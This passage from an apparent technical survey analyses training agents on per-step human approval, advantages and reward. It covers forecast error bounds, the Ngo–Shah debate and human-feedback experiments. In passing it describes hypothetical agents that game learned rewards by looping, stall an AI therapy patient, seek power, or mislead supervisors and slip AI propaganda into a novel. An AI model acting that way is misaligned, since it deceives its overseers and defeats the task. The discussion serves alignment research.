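Jia and colleagues use a two-step task to prove that no such guarantee is possible for action values. The first action earns nothing and leads to state $b$ or state $c$. In $b$ the agent can earn 1 or 0, and in $c$ it can earn 2/3 or 1/2. The best plan is to go to $b$ and earn 1. The reference policy takes the worse option in both states, so going to $b$ has an action value of 0 and going to $c$ has an action value of 1/2. A learner that sums action values computes $0 + 1 = 1$ for the route through $b$ and $1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6$ for the route through $c$. It therefore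 chooses $c$ and earns 2/3, which is 1/3 less than the best plan earns.

The advantages sum to 1 for $b$ and $1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3$ for $c$, which are the true returns. A myopic learner would go to $c$ under either score, because $c$ is ahead by 1/2 on the first step. The advantages of a bad reference policy are therefore safe only for a learner that sums them. This constructed example shows that action values can mislead, but not how often they do.

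Jia and colleagues' main theorem raises the question of whether step scores are needed. Given a set of finished runs with only a total score for each, a learner can fit step rewards whose sums match the totals. They prove that this takes at most polynomially more data than learning from true step rewards, provided the runs cover the relevant states and actions. They suspect that any advantage of step scores in practice comes from the learning algorithms. But a polynomial increase can still be large. Their error bound grows as $H^{3/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run, so the number of runs needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows as $H^3$. Going from 5 steps to 50 multiplies it by 1,000. The result also applies only to data already collected and does not address the harm a bad step may do while an agent is working.

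### A judgment can mix reward and forecast

People do not usually separate what a step has achieved from what they expect it to lead to. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model this mixture for a person who compares two short stretches of behaviour. The person scores each by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward earned so far plus the value the person assigns to the last state:

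$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T).$$

The person is more likely to choose the stretch with the higher score when the difference between the two scores is larger. A chess player whose only goal is to win may prefer a sequence that captures the queen because it helps them win. A learning algorithm based on the assumption that people judge only the reward earned so far would infer that the player values capturing queens for its own sake.

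$V$ represents the person's beliefs, which can be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy prove that such choices still reveal the person's goals if a reward function can express the person's preferences over complete futures and the person compares short stretches by imagining how each would continue. The imagined continuations don't have to be accurate. Under these conditions, if a pair of functions $r$ and $V$ accounts for all the choices, $r$ ranks complete futures as the person does.

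They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid. One knew the walls were solid, while the other thought the robot could leave through one wall and re-enter through the opposite one, and so placed a high value on every corner. The learner recovered the same reward from both, with an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. It learned more slowly when the forecasts carried more weight, and faster when both stretches ended in the same state, because the forecasts then cancelled out.

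Advantages do not have this protection against false beliefs. The person who thinks the grid wraps around gives a high advantage to walking into the wall, and a learner that uses those advantages as rewards will walk into it. The identity fails because the person calculates the advantages for a different environment from the one the learner is in. It holds for any policy's advantage, so the person can be wrong about how the agent will behave, but not about what its actions do.

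Under this model, the approval score for a single step is its bootstrapped return, $r + V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. If each action always leads to the same next state, a score of 0.8 could mean no reward and a next state worth 0.8, or a reward of 0.8 and a next state worth nothing. A designer cannot distinguish these cases using only approvals of single steps, and would also need another kind of judgment, such as a comparison of longer stretches.

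### Three states in which a small mistake is enough

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy examine what happens when a learner does not separate the two. Their example is a task that never ends and has three states:

- a *common* state, with a reward of 0, where choosing to move succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$;
- an *instrumental goal*, with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on;
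- a *terminal goal*, with a large reward $M$, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The person wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy always moves, which gives an average of $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 0.97, because the agent spends 98% of its time waiting in the common state. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, which gives an average of −1.

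Suppose the learner's reward function is right except that it gives the instrumental goal +5 instead of −1, as an approver might when they see that the agent is one step from success. Staying at the instrumental goal then earns 5 per step, while always moving earns about 1.03, so the learner stays and the person gets the worst possible result.

The first theorem generalises this. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward *conflates* reward and value to degree $\beta$ if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

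$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

where $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best policy, measured relative to the average reward. For any fixed degree above zero, however small, the learner ends up with an average of −1 once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the conditions in their proof put the threshold at a $\beta$ of about 0.02. A reward function that is 98% right can therefore produce the worst possible policy.

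The second theorem shows how such a reward function might arise. Suppose a person compares pairs of single moves from the same state and judges them by bootstrapped return, while the learner assumes that the person judges only reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the person's value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation ($\beta = 1$). This happens because the reward of the shared starting state cancels in every comparison, leaving only the person's forecasts to learn from.

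The third theorem combines the two and shows that if the person's forecasts are correct and the learner makes this assumption, the learner gets −1 in the three-state task for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, provided $M$ exceeds $(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that means any $M$ above about 1.01. Better forecasting would not help, because the error lies entirely in how the learner uses the person's answers.

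Marklund and colleagues attribute the failure to two properties of the environment. The agent cannot often visit the states with high reward, and it can linger in promising states that give less reward than average. The software task has both properties if the agent can revise its test, because it can deliver the fix only once. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that learns its reward from choices between transcripts of treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Persuading a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is a promising step, and a cured patient stops coming. A therapist that sums approvals might therefore repeat that step indefinitely.

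The theorems about severe failure apply only to the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work and expect real reward functions to mix reward and value less neatly than their definition requires. They cite a case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge in which an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going to the key.

### When a learned advantage does little harm as a reward

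Methods that learn rewards from human preferences often work, which is puzzling if adding up forecasts is so dangerous. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. They assume that people comparing two stretches of behaviour prefer the one that departs less from the best possible decisions. A learner that treats these preferences as being about reward ends up estimating the *optimal advantage*, the advantage relative to the best policy.

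Adding up approvals as if they were rewards is harmless when each approval equals the exact optimal advantage. The best action in every state then scores 0 and all others score less, so the highest possible total is 0, and only an optimal policy achieves it. This holds for any discount factor. Using the optimal advantage as a reward is also a form of potential-based shaping, with the value under the best policy as the potential.

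An estimate may lack this property. Adding the same constant to every score does not change which of two equally long stretches scores higher, so the preferences do not determine the constant. In the software task, the optimal advantages are 0 for writing the test, revising it and using it, and −0.3 for patching at once. If every score is 0.05 too high, each revision adds 0.05 to the total, and the agent gains by revising forever. If every score is 0.35 too low, writing and using the test totals −0.70 while patching at once scores −0.65, so the agent patches at once. The constant does not affect a learner that picks the action with the highest score in each state.

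Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grid tasks with simulated preferences. In 1,080 runs, they compared an agent that summed the learned advantages as rewards with one that took the action with the highest advantage in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the highest total advantage of any loop predicted which agent would do better. When that total was positive, the summing agent never finished, so it did worse in tasks where the best policy finishes. When it was negative, the summing agent always finished, so it did worse in tasks where the best policy keeps going. In the other two runs, both agents were close to optimal.

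Two remedies reduced the problem. When Knox and colleagues shifted the scores so that the best action in each state scored exactly 0, they observed no difference between the two agents. They advise against this in practice because it can change which policy is best if people were judging reward. The second remedy was to include stretches that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each step after the end. This gives the learner a reference point for the constant, and it moved the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

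Q-learning needed less experience when it treated the learned advantage as a reward than when it used the task's true reward, because the advantage scores already contained the information needed to act well. But an agent with good advantage estimates can skip this training and take the highest-scoring action. Knox and colleagues consider that the better use of the estimates, and still warn designers that summing the scores often biases an agent towards or against finishing.

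## Theory: what the approver has to forecast, and how accurately

An agent that always takes the action with the highest approval score leaves the forecasting to the approver. Its performance on the task then depends on what the approver expects to happen after each step and how accurate those expectations are.

The approver has to forecast what the agent will do next, how the environment will respond, and which later steps they themselves will approve. In the software task, this includes forecasting $p$, the probability that the agent uses the test it has written, and the success rate of the fix, which is 0.9 with the test and 0.4 without. If the test raised the success rate only to 0.65, then with $p = 0.8$ writing it would be worth $0.8 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.6$, no more than patching immediately.

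The approver also has to forecast their own later verdicts, which are easy to forget. Suppose the agent, without intervention, uses its test only one time in five. The approver will refuse a fraction $q$ of the patches that ignore the test, and after a refusal the agent uses it. The probability that the agent uses the test then rises to $0.2 + 0.8q$, and writing the test is worth $0.5 + 0.4q$, which exceeds 0.6 when $q$ is above 0.25. An approver who will refuse more than a quarter of the patches that ignore the test is therefore right to approve writing it, even though the agent usually ignores its tests. The same approval may be a mistake if a less attentive colleague takes over before the patch arrives.

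### Whose continuation to assume

The approver can imagine the agent finishing the task as it usually would, the approver taking over and finishing it, or the best possible finish. Suppose the agent uses its tests one time in five, the approver would use them nine times in ten, and nobody will refuse the later patch. Patching at once is worth 0.6 under all three assumptions, because it ends the task.

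| Assumed continuation | Probability of using the test | Forecast for writing the test | Preferred opening | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's actual policy | 0.2 | 0.50 | Patch at once | 0.60 |
| What the approver would do | 0.9 | 0.85 | Write the test | 0.50 |
| The best possible | 1.0 | 0.90 | Write the test | 0.50 |

The break-even point is $p = 0.4$, where $0.4 + 0.5p = 0.6$. An approver who assumes $p = 0.8$ when the truth is 0.2 overestimates the value of writing the test by 0.3, but loses only 0.1, the difference between 0.6 and 0.5. An approver who assumes 0.2 when the truth is 0.8 loses 0.2. Assuming 0.8 when the truth is 0.5 loses nothing, because both are above the break-even point.

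The approver could also ask the agent for its plan. If the agent reliably states beforehand whether it will use the test, the approver can approve the test when the agent will use it and otherwise have the agent patch immediately. The success rate is then $0.9p + 0.6(1-p)$.

| True $p$ | Best result knowing only $p$ | Result with a reliable plan | Worth of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
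| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

For an approver who knows $p$, the plan is worth most at the break-even point, where $p$ alone gives no reason to prefer either opening. It is worth even more to an approver who assumes $p$ is 0.8 when it is 0.2, raising the success rate from 0.50 to 0.66. But if an agent always claims it will use the test, the claim gives no information, and an approver who believes it has a success rate of 0.50, lower than if they ignored the claim and patched at once. The approver can make the agent's statement more reliable by refusing any later patch that departs from it.

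### Learning from an expert's cost of finishing

In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) introduced AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), a training method that learns from the cost of having an expert finish a task. After a first round of watching the expert, the learner starts each task with its current policy. At a random moment the program interrupts it and tries some action, and then the expert takes over and finishes the task. The program records the cost of the rest of the task, which the expert can also estimate. The learner then fits a policy that chooses the actions with the lowest cost over all the data so far, and uses that policy in the next round. The data therefore come from situations the learner gets into.

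Ross and Bagnell ask for costs because agreement with an expert can be a poor guide. A car that learns only to agree with an expert driver may learn to drive straight off a cliff, because after that the expert would just keep the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate. An approver who asks only "would I have done the same?" may encourage this mistake. Even a crude estimate of what happens after the car leaves the road would prevent it.

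Their guarantee compares the learner with the expert. Translated from costs into returns, with $\mu$ for the expert's policy and $H$ for the number of steps, it is

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\mu) - H(\epsilon_{\text{class}} + \epsilon_{\text{regret}}),$$

less a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. The quantity $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ measures how far, on average per step, the best policy the learner can represent falls short of the actions that the expert's forecasts rank highest. The quantity $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ measures how far the learning algorithm falls short of that best policy, and it goes to zero with a suitable algorithm.

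Problems arise when the expert is much better than any policy available to the learner. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on either side and a longer, safe one. The expert takes the narrow road without difficulty, so its costs are lower there, and the learner takes that road too and eventually falls off. In the software task, suppose the learner can be trained to use its tests at most one time in five. An expert who always uses the test values writing it at 0.9. The learner writes the test, then falls short by $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ at the next step. The guaranteed success rate is at least $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, which is exactly what the learner gets, although it could have had 0.6 by patching at once.

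SEARN, an earlier method, records the cost of finishing under the learner's current policy, so that cost would reflect the danger of the narrow road. Ross and Bagnell say this can be impractical for imitation learning, and that people who use SEARN usually use the expert's continuation instead.

### Why the best-scoring step need not lead to the best result

Forecasting the agent's actual policy, which $\mu$ now denotes, also has a limitation. In every state at least one action has an advantage of zero or more. An agent that always takes the action with the highest advantage therefore makes every term in the performance difference identity zero or positive, so its expected return is at least that of $\mu$. This argument does not show that the agent reaches the best possible return.

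One example is the agent that picks each opening half the time but uses its tests only three times in ten. If it follows the scores, it always patches at once. This raises its success rate from 0.575 to 0.6, while the best policy reaches 0.9.

A second round of forecasts could close the gap. If training also covered the state after writing the test, the agent has learned to use the test, because using it scores 0.9 and ignoring it scores 0.4. An approver who accounts for this now values writing the test at 0.9, and the agent reaches the best policy. Alternating between forecasting and improving in this way is called *policy iteration*. The approver has to notice that the agent has changed, which is difficult when the agent has stopped writing tests, because the approver then never sees it use one.

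*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) describes AggreVaTe as one approximate step of policy iteration, starting from the expert. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) conclude in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* that such a learner can outperform an imperfect expert but may still be far from the best policy.

### How much an inaccurate forecast can cost

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors in value estimates could ruin an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate. Let $e$ be the largest error in any action value, measured against the best possible continuation. If the agent prefers action $b$ to the best action $a$, then $b$'s estimate is at least as high as $a$'s. The estimate for $a$ can be too low by $e$ and the one for $b$ too high by $e$, so $b$ is really worse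 by at most $2e$. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, and with discounting the losses add up to at most

$$2e + \gamma\,2e + \gamma^2\,2e + \dots = \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Over $H$ steps without discounting, the same argument gives a bound of $2eH$. When the forecasts are for states instead of actions and the immediate rewards are known, the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give the slightly smaller bound $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$.

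These bounds are weak for long tasks. Suppose an approver forecasts the probability of success to within 0.05 at each of 20 steps. The bound is then $2 \times 0.05 \times 20 = 2$, which is uninformative when the return cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the approver would have to be accurate to within 0.0025. Estimating a success rate of 0.8 with a standard error that small takes 25,600 rollouts of a single action.

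Actual losses can come close to the bound. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent has written its test. Using the test is worth 0.9, and revising it once before using it is worth $0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.891$. If the approver scores using it at 0.895 and revising it at 0.896, each score is off by only 0.005, but the agent revises the test forever and loses 0.9. The bound is $2 \times 0.005 / 0.01 = 1$.

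Singh and Yee warn that, with strong discounting, an agent that never reaches its goal may have only a very small loss. If the goal is 50 steps away and $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for reaching it is worth only about 0.005 at the start.

The bound also assumes that the approver is trying to forecast the best continuation. If a careless agent will get 0.5 from writing a test, but the best continuation gets 0.9, then a correct forecast of the agent's 0.5 counts as an error of 0.4.

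### Errors matter only when they change the choice

A worst-case bound ignores how different the available actions are. If the best action leads the next best by a gap $g$ and every forecast is wrong by less than $g/2$, the best action still scores highest. Kolomeytsev (2026) uses the same condition in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, where a score error of size $\Lambda$ can change the choice only if the gap is at most $2\Lambda$.

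With $p = 0.8$, the gap at the start of the software task is 0.2, so errors below 0.1 are harmless. After the agent has written the test, the gap between using and ignoring it is 0.5, so errors below 0.25 are harmless. If the approver knows the value of one option exactly, the error in the other can be nearly as large as the whole gap. Steps are difficult when many options are almost equally good, but a wrong choice there loses little value unless the agent repeats it, as it does when it keeps revising the test.

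*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) finds that noise does most damage when the gap is about as large as the noise itself. To see why, suppose the error in the difference between two forecasts follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| True gap | Probability of choosing the worse action | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
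| 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

Errors that many states share are an exception, because they don't average out. For example, if an approver overrates everything that happens after a complete rewrite of the code, a step that leads to a rewrite can look best even though it is much worse than the alternatives.

Farahmand (2011) used gaps to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. He proved that the loss is at most of order $e^{1+\zeta}$, where $\zeta \ge 0$ measures how rarely small gaps occur. With $\zeta = 1$, making the forecasts ten times as accurate reduces the bound on the loss a hundredfold. Kolomeytsev proved a related result and gave a one-step example where its exponent cannot be improved. Another of his examples shows that a lasting error in the scores can keep the loss above a fixed level. Experiments are needed to find out how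 accurately people forecast real tasks and how much noise in their forecasts a trained agent can tolerate.

### Forecasting to the next milestone

Bootstrapping offers the approver a way to shorten the forecast. If someone has already established what a milestone is worth, the approver only has to judge how likely the step is to reach it. For a forecast over the next $k$ steps,

$$Q_\pi(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V_\pi(s_{t+k})\big].$$

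Suppose a test that reproduces the fault is a milestone worth 0.8, and an agent that fails to write one can still patch the code, which is worth 0.6. One way of writing the test succeeds with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.7, so the first is worth $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.78$ and the second 0.74. As long as the milestone is worth more than the fallback, the approver can rank the two actions by how likely they are to produce the test, without thinking about the final fix. If the milestone were really worth 0.7, the actions would be worth 0.69 and 0.67, in the same order. But the value of a milestone depends on the agent, so an approver who has learned it from one agent can be wrong about another.

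Successive forecasts also give the approver a test that does not require waiting for final results. With no reward in between and no discounting, the consistency condition behind bootstrapping reduces to

$$V_\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[V_\pi(s_{t+1})].$$

An approver's forecasts should rise and fall during a task, but over many tasks the changes should average zero. Suppose an approver forecasts 0.9 whenever the agent has just written a test, expecting the agent to use it. The agent does so four times in five, and the approver's next forecast is 0.9 when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't. These next forecasts average 0.8, so the forecast falls by 0.1 on average. Their standard deviation is 0.2, so their average over 16 tasks has a standard error of 0.05, and the fall is two standard errors. Final results have twice the standard deviation, so it would take 64 tasks to reach the same precision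 with them.

An approver can pass this test for drift and still be useless. If the agent succeeds in 70% of its tasks, an approver who always forecasts 0.7 shows no drift on average, even when the results come in. To detect the problem, someone has to sort the forecasts by situation. If 90% of the tasks where the agent has used its test succeed, a forecast of 0.7 is too low for those tasks.

Drift can also mean that the approver is forecasting a continuation that the agent doesn't always follow. If the agent writes a test half the time and uses it four times in five, an approver who assumes the best continuation starts by forecasting a 0.9 chance of success. After the first step, the forecast is 0.9 if the agent has written the test and 0.6 if it has patched at once, for an average of 0.75. The approver's forecasts are correct for the best policy, so the total drift by the end, $0.7 - 0.9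 = -0.2$, is the difference between the agent's success rate and that of the best policy.

Estimates can be nearly consistent with one another and still have a large error. Singh and Yee note that computing the error $e$ directly requires knowing the best values, but that $e$ is at most the largest mismatch between a state's estimate and the best estimate one step ahead, divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a largest mismatch of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.2.

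### Trading lookahead for forecast quality

The forecasting does not have to be done entirely by the approver or entirely by the agent. Sun and colleagues study an agent that plans $k$ steps ahead and relies on an expert's estimate for everything after that. If the estimate is perfect, $k = 1$ is enough, and the agent can act on each score as it comes. If the estimate is off by $e$, they construct a task in which an agent with $k = 1$ loses at least an amount of order $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. For larger $k$ they prove that the loss is at most of order

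$$\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\,e.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor multiplying $e$ is 19 for one step of planning, 3.4 for five, 1.5 for ten and 0.6 for twenty. A few steps of planning therefore make up for a considerable loss of accuracy, although these figures leave out constants. The proof also assumes that a single policy can be best over the next $k$ steps from every state. This assumption can fail, because the best action may depend on how many of the $k$ steps remain.

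Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, make the division gradual. They start from a *heuristic* $h(s)$, a guess at the best achievable value of each state, and choose a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The agent then learns with a changed reward and a smaller discount factor:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma.$$

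With $\lambda = 0$ the agent is myopic and relies entirely on the heuristic $h$ to value the future, while with $\lambda = 1$ it ignores the heuristic and solves the original task. Adding forecasts to the reward does not count the same future success repeatedly, because the smaller discount factor $\lambda\gamma$ reduces the weight on the agent's own future returns by the share that the heuristic supplies. If $h$ is the true best value $V_*$, the two shares add up to $(1-\lambda)\gamma V_* + \lambda\gamma V_* = \gamma V_*$.

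Cheng and colleagues split the agent's loss into a regret, for not having solved the changed task perfectly, and a bias, for having solved the changed task instead of the real one. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the changed task easier to learn but increases the agent's dependence on the heuristic. If the heuristic is within $e$ of the best values, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

$$\frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,e.$$

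At $\gamma = 0.95$ this is $400e$ for $\lambda = 0$ and about $8e$ for $\lambda = 0.9$. The bound is loose, since the one in *Upper bounds on policy loss* is only $38e$ for a myopic learner. Adding a constant to every forecast has no effect in this setting, where tasks never end. In a task that ends, the constant would also have to be added to the final state's value to have no effect. An approver who subtracted 0.25 only from the value of unfinished work would rate writing the test at 0.55, below patching immediately.

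Their small example shows that a forecast of poor behaviour can be more useful than a forecast of better behaviour. An agent starts on the third square of a row of ten, and the best policy always moves right. One heuristic gives each square's value for an agent that moves at random, and the other gives its value for a short-sighted agent. The random agent earns less than the short-sighted one from the starting square, but its values follow the same trend along the row as the best policy's values. The learner found the best policy at $\lambda = 0.5$ and below when it used the random agent's values. With the short-sighted agent's values, it failed at 0.5 and succeeded only as $\lambda$ approached 1.

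Cheng and colleagues also find that overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates, because an overestimate attracts the agent and can do harm anywhere it goes, while an underestimate does harm only in states that the best policy would visit. They call a heuristic *improvable* if, in every state, at least one action leads to an expected reward plus discounted next forecast that is no lower than the current forecast. An improvable heuristic avoids the bias from overestimates. For an approver, this suggests giving low forecasts to unfamiliar states and checking that a state with a high forecast offers at least one step that meets this condition.

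In tests on simulated robots with 30 random seeds per setting, the method approached the best performance on a sparse-reward reaching task much faster than a standard algorithm, which struggled to learn. It also learned faster in most of the other tasks, though the gain was small for one robot and another may have settled on a worse solution. The standard algorithm performed worse with potential-based rewards than with the original reward. Potential-based rewards preserve the best policy, but they give the agent no indication that it can stop looking so far ahead.

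### Ngo and Shah on who should do the forecasting

Some proposals for safe AI train an agent only on a supervisor's approval of each action, which moves the forecasting from the agent to the supervisor. In 2020, two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah (not the Shah who analysed COACH), discussed whether this move makes sense. Ngo argued that relying only on approval makes training much harder without a clear gain in safety.

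In his example, an agent sends an e-mail, and the supervisor of a myopic learner has to decide immediately whether that was good. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor can give the action a reward of 0 and wait for the reply. If the reply shows that the e-mail worked, the supervisor rewards the agent then, and the learning algorithm credits the earlier decision to send it. For the same reason, Ngo thought that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if people had needed to understand the merits of each move instead of recording who won.

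Ngo also argued that approval does not remove the agent's reason to plan. Any approval function $M(s,a)$ is the best action value for some reward, which for actions with a predictable next state $s'$ is

$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

In the software task, an approver who assumes the best continuation gives 0.9 both to writing the test and to using it. With $\gamma = 1$, the formula turns these approvals into the true expected rewards, 0 and 0.9 respectively. An agent trained on the approvals and one trained on the rewards have the same best policy, and planning ahead helps both find it.

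Shah agreed that approval is a handicap if people can specify the right reward, and that training on single steps does not stop an agent from thinking many steps ahead. But he replied that someone has to forecast in any case, since nobody can wait a hundred years to judge one action, and that people cannot yet trust an agent to forecast according to what they consider good. His main argument was that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. He pointed to a boat-racing agent that went round in circles to collect points. A person judging its actions would not have approved of the circling.

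The error bounds do not settle this in Shah's favour, because they are the same for rewards and approvals. If every reward is wrong by at most $e$, the total for any policy is wrong by at most $eH$, so the agent loses at most $2eH$. The example of the agent that keeps revising its test also shows that tiny errors in approval can be ruinous for a myopic learner. Shah's claim therefore depends on which errors people make in practice, and a person watching the tenth revision would probably stop approving. Ngo replied that the same person, watching as carefully, could also penalise the behaviour through the reward.

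They disagreed about harmful plans for a similar reason. Ngo imagined a supervisor who approves whatever will lead to more berries, and who would therefore approve of gaining power if that helps to collect them. Shah replied that the supervisor would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo thought a supervisor giving rewards could do the same, but Shah held that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

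Shah also questioned whether approval has to come before the results. A supervisor could let the whole task run and then approve or reject each action. Ngo accepted that this would make training easier, and called it semi-myopic. But if a series of actions misleads the supervisor into thinking the outcome is excellent, the supervisor will approve all of them. Shah agreed that a supervisor worried about manipulation over a given number of steps should not wait that many steps before judging.

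Ngo doubted that judging early would be enough. He described an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and a detailed enough prediction would contain the propaganda. A vaguer prediction might protect the supervisor, but it would not be enough to judge work in which details matter, such as making particular nuts and bolts for a rocket months before anyone needs them.

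Shah thought the main disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. He thought they mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. His example was that most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, without first working out the results. He also expected supervisors to be more capable than the agents they train, with help from other AI systems that break a judgment into smaller questions or argue the opposing sides. Ngo broadly agreed about the point in dispute, and thought the answer would depend on the details of how that help works.

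## Experiments with people who train agents by feedback

When people reward or punish a single action, their feedback could represent a reward, an action value or an advantage, and the theory does not determine which. Researchers have tested this by asking people, mostly recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, to train simple agents such as a cartoon dog or a simulated robot in a maze.

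These trainers had an easier job than someone who approves the steps of a coding agent. The mazes were small, and the trainers knew the right route before they started, in some cases because they had steered the agent along it themselves. The experiments therefore show how people express forecasts that are easy to make, but not how well people forecast when nobody yet knows which step is right.

### The same step after bad, passable and good behaviour

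MacGlashan and colleagues asked participants to teach a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants first learned whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and watched examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs detoured around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every move, participants set a slider from −50 to 50, labeled with punishments (scolding, a mild electric shock) and rewards (praise, treats). Zero meant doing nothing.

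The dog's behaviour was scripted and didn't depend on the feedback. It behaved according to its type for two runs, then took the detour on the third regardless of type. The first move of the third run was therefore the same in all three groups, which differed only in how the dog had behaved before.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating of the move | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
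| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People praised the move when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The ratings for the bad dog differed significantly from those for each of the other dogs. Tiredness could explain the finding in earlier studies that trainers give less feedback as an agent learns, but it doesn't explain why one group praised the same move that another group punished.

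Stepping aside achieves nothing by itself, so a participant who rewarded a bad dog for it presumably expected the dog to then walk around the green squares, even though it had walked through them twice.

The ratings match the advantage only roughly. An alright dog that takes its usual detour is following its policy, so the move has an advantage of 0, but participants rated it −18.3. If the ratings followed the advantage, a good dog's lapse would have earned the harshest rating of the three. It did not, though the difference between the good and alright groups was not significant. Participants may have compared the detour with the shortest route as well as with the dog's record, or lost patience with an alright dog that had ignored two runs of feedback. The study is good evidence that people take the learner's current behaviour into account, but much weaker evidence that they report an advantage.

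### Trainers praise more than they blame

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) began with the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, which take the action with the highest predicted score. Twenty-seven had taught Tetris and 19 had taught mountain car, a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more positive reward than negative. Thomaz and Breazeal had seen the same tendency in an earlier experiment, where 16 of 18 trainers gave mostly positive feedback in the first quarter of the session, when the agent is usually at its worst.

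Generous scoring does not harm a myopic learner, but a learner that adds up the scores may loop to collect more praise instead of finishing the task. Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total a *positive circuit*. They ran six experiments to see how much damage such loops do and whether a designer can avoid them. In each, the agent fitted a model to the trainer's scores and used the model's output as its reward.

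| Task | Trainers analysed | What Knox and Stone varied |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, ending at the goal | 19, from earlier records | Discount factor, from 0 to 1 |
| Maze, ending at the goal | 42 | Discount factor: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 |
| Maze, restarting at the goal | 107 | The same five discount factors |
| Maze, with full or local planning | 59 | Planning method, and whether the task ends |
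| Mountain car, restarting at the goal | The same 19 | Discount factor, from 0 to 1 |
| Maze with a pit | 59 | Planning method, and whether the task ends |

In the first experiment, new agents learned mountain car from the 19 trainers' recorded feedback over 4,000 runs of at most 400 steps each. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 agents ended up with the worst possible performance, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of them did. Many had driven well at first but got worse as they learned more. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained with $\gamma = 1$ and saw all five repeating a loop. The agents were still doing well at collecting predicted praise, since every one of them collected more of it per run with $\gamma = 1$ than with $\gamma = 0$. But the trainers had given this feedback to a myopic agent and had no chance to react to one that was repeating a loop.

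In the second experiment, participants taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves, and the frog moved about every 0.8 seconds. Participants first steered the frog to the water themselves three times and had a practice session. In the real session, they used one key for reward and another for punishment, and could press repeatedly for emphasis. The session ended when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

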